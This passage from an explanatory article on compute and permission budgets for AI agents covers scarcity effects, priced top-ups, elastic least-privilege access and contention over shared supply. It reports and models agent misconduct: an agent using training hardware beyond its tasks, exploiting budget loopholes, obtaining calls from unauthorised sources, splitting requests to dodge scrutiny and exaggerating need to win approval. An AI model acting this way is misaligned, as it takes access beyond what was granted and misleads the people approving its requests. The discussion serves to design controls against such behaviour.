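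Scarcity can also make agents do less. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents with 15 turns per task did favours for another agent in 86% of cases. The rate fell to 43% with 8 turns and to zero with 4, though the agents with 4 turns still completed 98% of their own tasks. An explicit instruction to help raised the rate at 4 turns to 87%, so they could have helped within that budget. Here a tight budget kept agents to their own tasks, which a developer worried about needless activity might want, but it also stopped them from giving unrequested help.

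*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's ROME agent, confirms that during actual training the agent used the hardware for purposes its tasks neither requested nor required. The report doesn't link this to a tight budget.

### Ways to limit the incentive

If a developer makes the budget impossible to enlarge, attempts to get more earn nothing, so training doesn't reinforce them. Lamb and colleagues used budgets like this but didn't test whether the agents would look for ways around them. A fixed budget still has a shadow price, so an agent would gain from any loophole the developer had overlooked. *Concordat* (2026) describes software in which an agent that delegates work to another gives it part of its own budget. An early version accepted negative transfers, which an agent could have used to enlarge its own budget.

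Charged top-ups let the agent get more calls when a task justifies them. If a solved task is worth $2 and a call costs the developer 3 cents, the matching charge per call is 0.015 of the reward for a solved task. With a hard cap of 7 calls, the nine extra calls that a hard task needs would reduce the agent's reward by 0.135, leaving a gain of 0.865, and the agent would request no extra calls for an easy task.

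A fair price for top-ups also makes other ways of getting calls less attractive. Under the average limit, eight calls from an unauthorised source were worth 0.5 to the agent. If it can buy eight for 0.12, getting them elsewhere saves it at most 0.12. A developer who sets a very high price to discourage purchases loses much of this benefit.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a detailed scheme of this kind for access rights. An agent starts with few rights and pays for any others by the minute, from a budget that refills over time. In the paper's example, an agent repairing software first pays for permission to read the code, adds permission to change it once it has found the fault, and gives up both when it finishes. This costs 93 units, whereas taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240.

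Repeated requests incur a surcharge. In the example settings, it is 25% for a second request made immediately after the first, and it halves every 30 minutes. An agent that splits a large request into many small ones to avoid scrutiny therefore incurs the surcharge. For call budgets, the surcharge could also penalise honest mistakes, because the models that Lin and colleagues tested usually underestimated what they still needed and would often have to request more.

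If the budget can't cover a request, the owner decides whether to top it up. A top-up covers only the rights requested, in that session and task, and expires with them, so the agent can't save it for later. The scheme is a proposal with an illustrative simulation, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether agents would respond to the prices. They suggest using the costs as a training reward and testing whether the agent's restraint carries over to new tools. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023) offers some mathematical theory of refillable budgets in general, but it doesn't predict what a language model would learn from them.

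Training on both scarce and generous budgets worked in the key mazes, but the 10% figure is specific to that game. Lamb and colleagues also trained their language-model agents on a range of budgets, the largest of which was usually more than the agents needed. Researchers could test for gathering by giving agents an option to buy more calls and counting how often they use it when their budget already covers the task. If agents trained only on scarce budgets bought more than agents trained on a mixture, scarcity would be the likely cause.

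Having a person decide each request helps only if the person sometimes refuses. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's finding that users approved 93% of a coding agent's permission prompts. If people approved requests for calls as readily, asking for eight calls would be worth 0.93 × 0.5, or about 0.47, almost as much as if approval were automatic. Training that rewards the final result would also favour whatever wording gets requests approved, including exaggerated claims of need. The researchers therefore recommend building the explanation shown to the owner from the system's own records rather than the agent's account.

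The number of requests may need a limit too. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tests a budget for an agent's optional questions to its user. Once the budget runs out, the software blocks further optional questions and prompts the agent to proceed with the information it has. Confirmations that the rules require don't count towards the budget. The same limit could apply to requests for more calls, although the experiments cover only questions to the user.

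Approving requests one at a time works less well when several agents share a supply. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five agents that each ask one server for between 2 and 8 units of computing power. If all five ask for 8, the server gives each only 8 × (20/40)² = 2. Assuming the cuts start when the total passes 20, five agents that ask for 4 each get 4, but if one of them asks for 8 instead, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8. Each agent gains by asking for more, but all of them lose if everyone does. A price that rises with total demand would discourage this, whereas a person who sees only one reasonable request at a time would probably approve them all.
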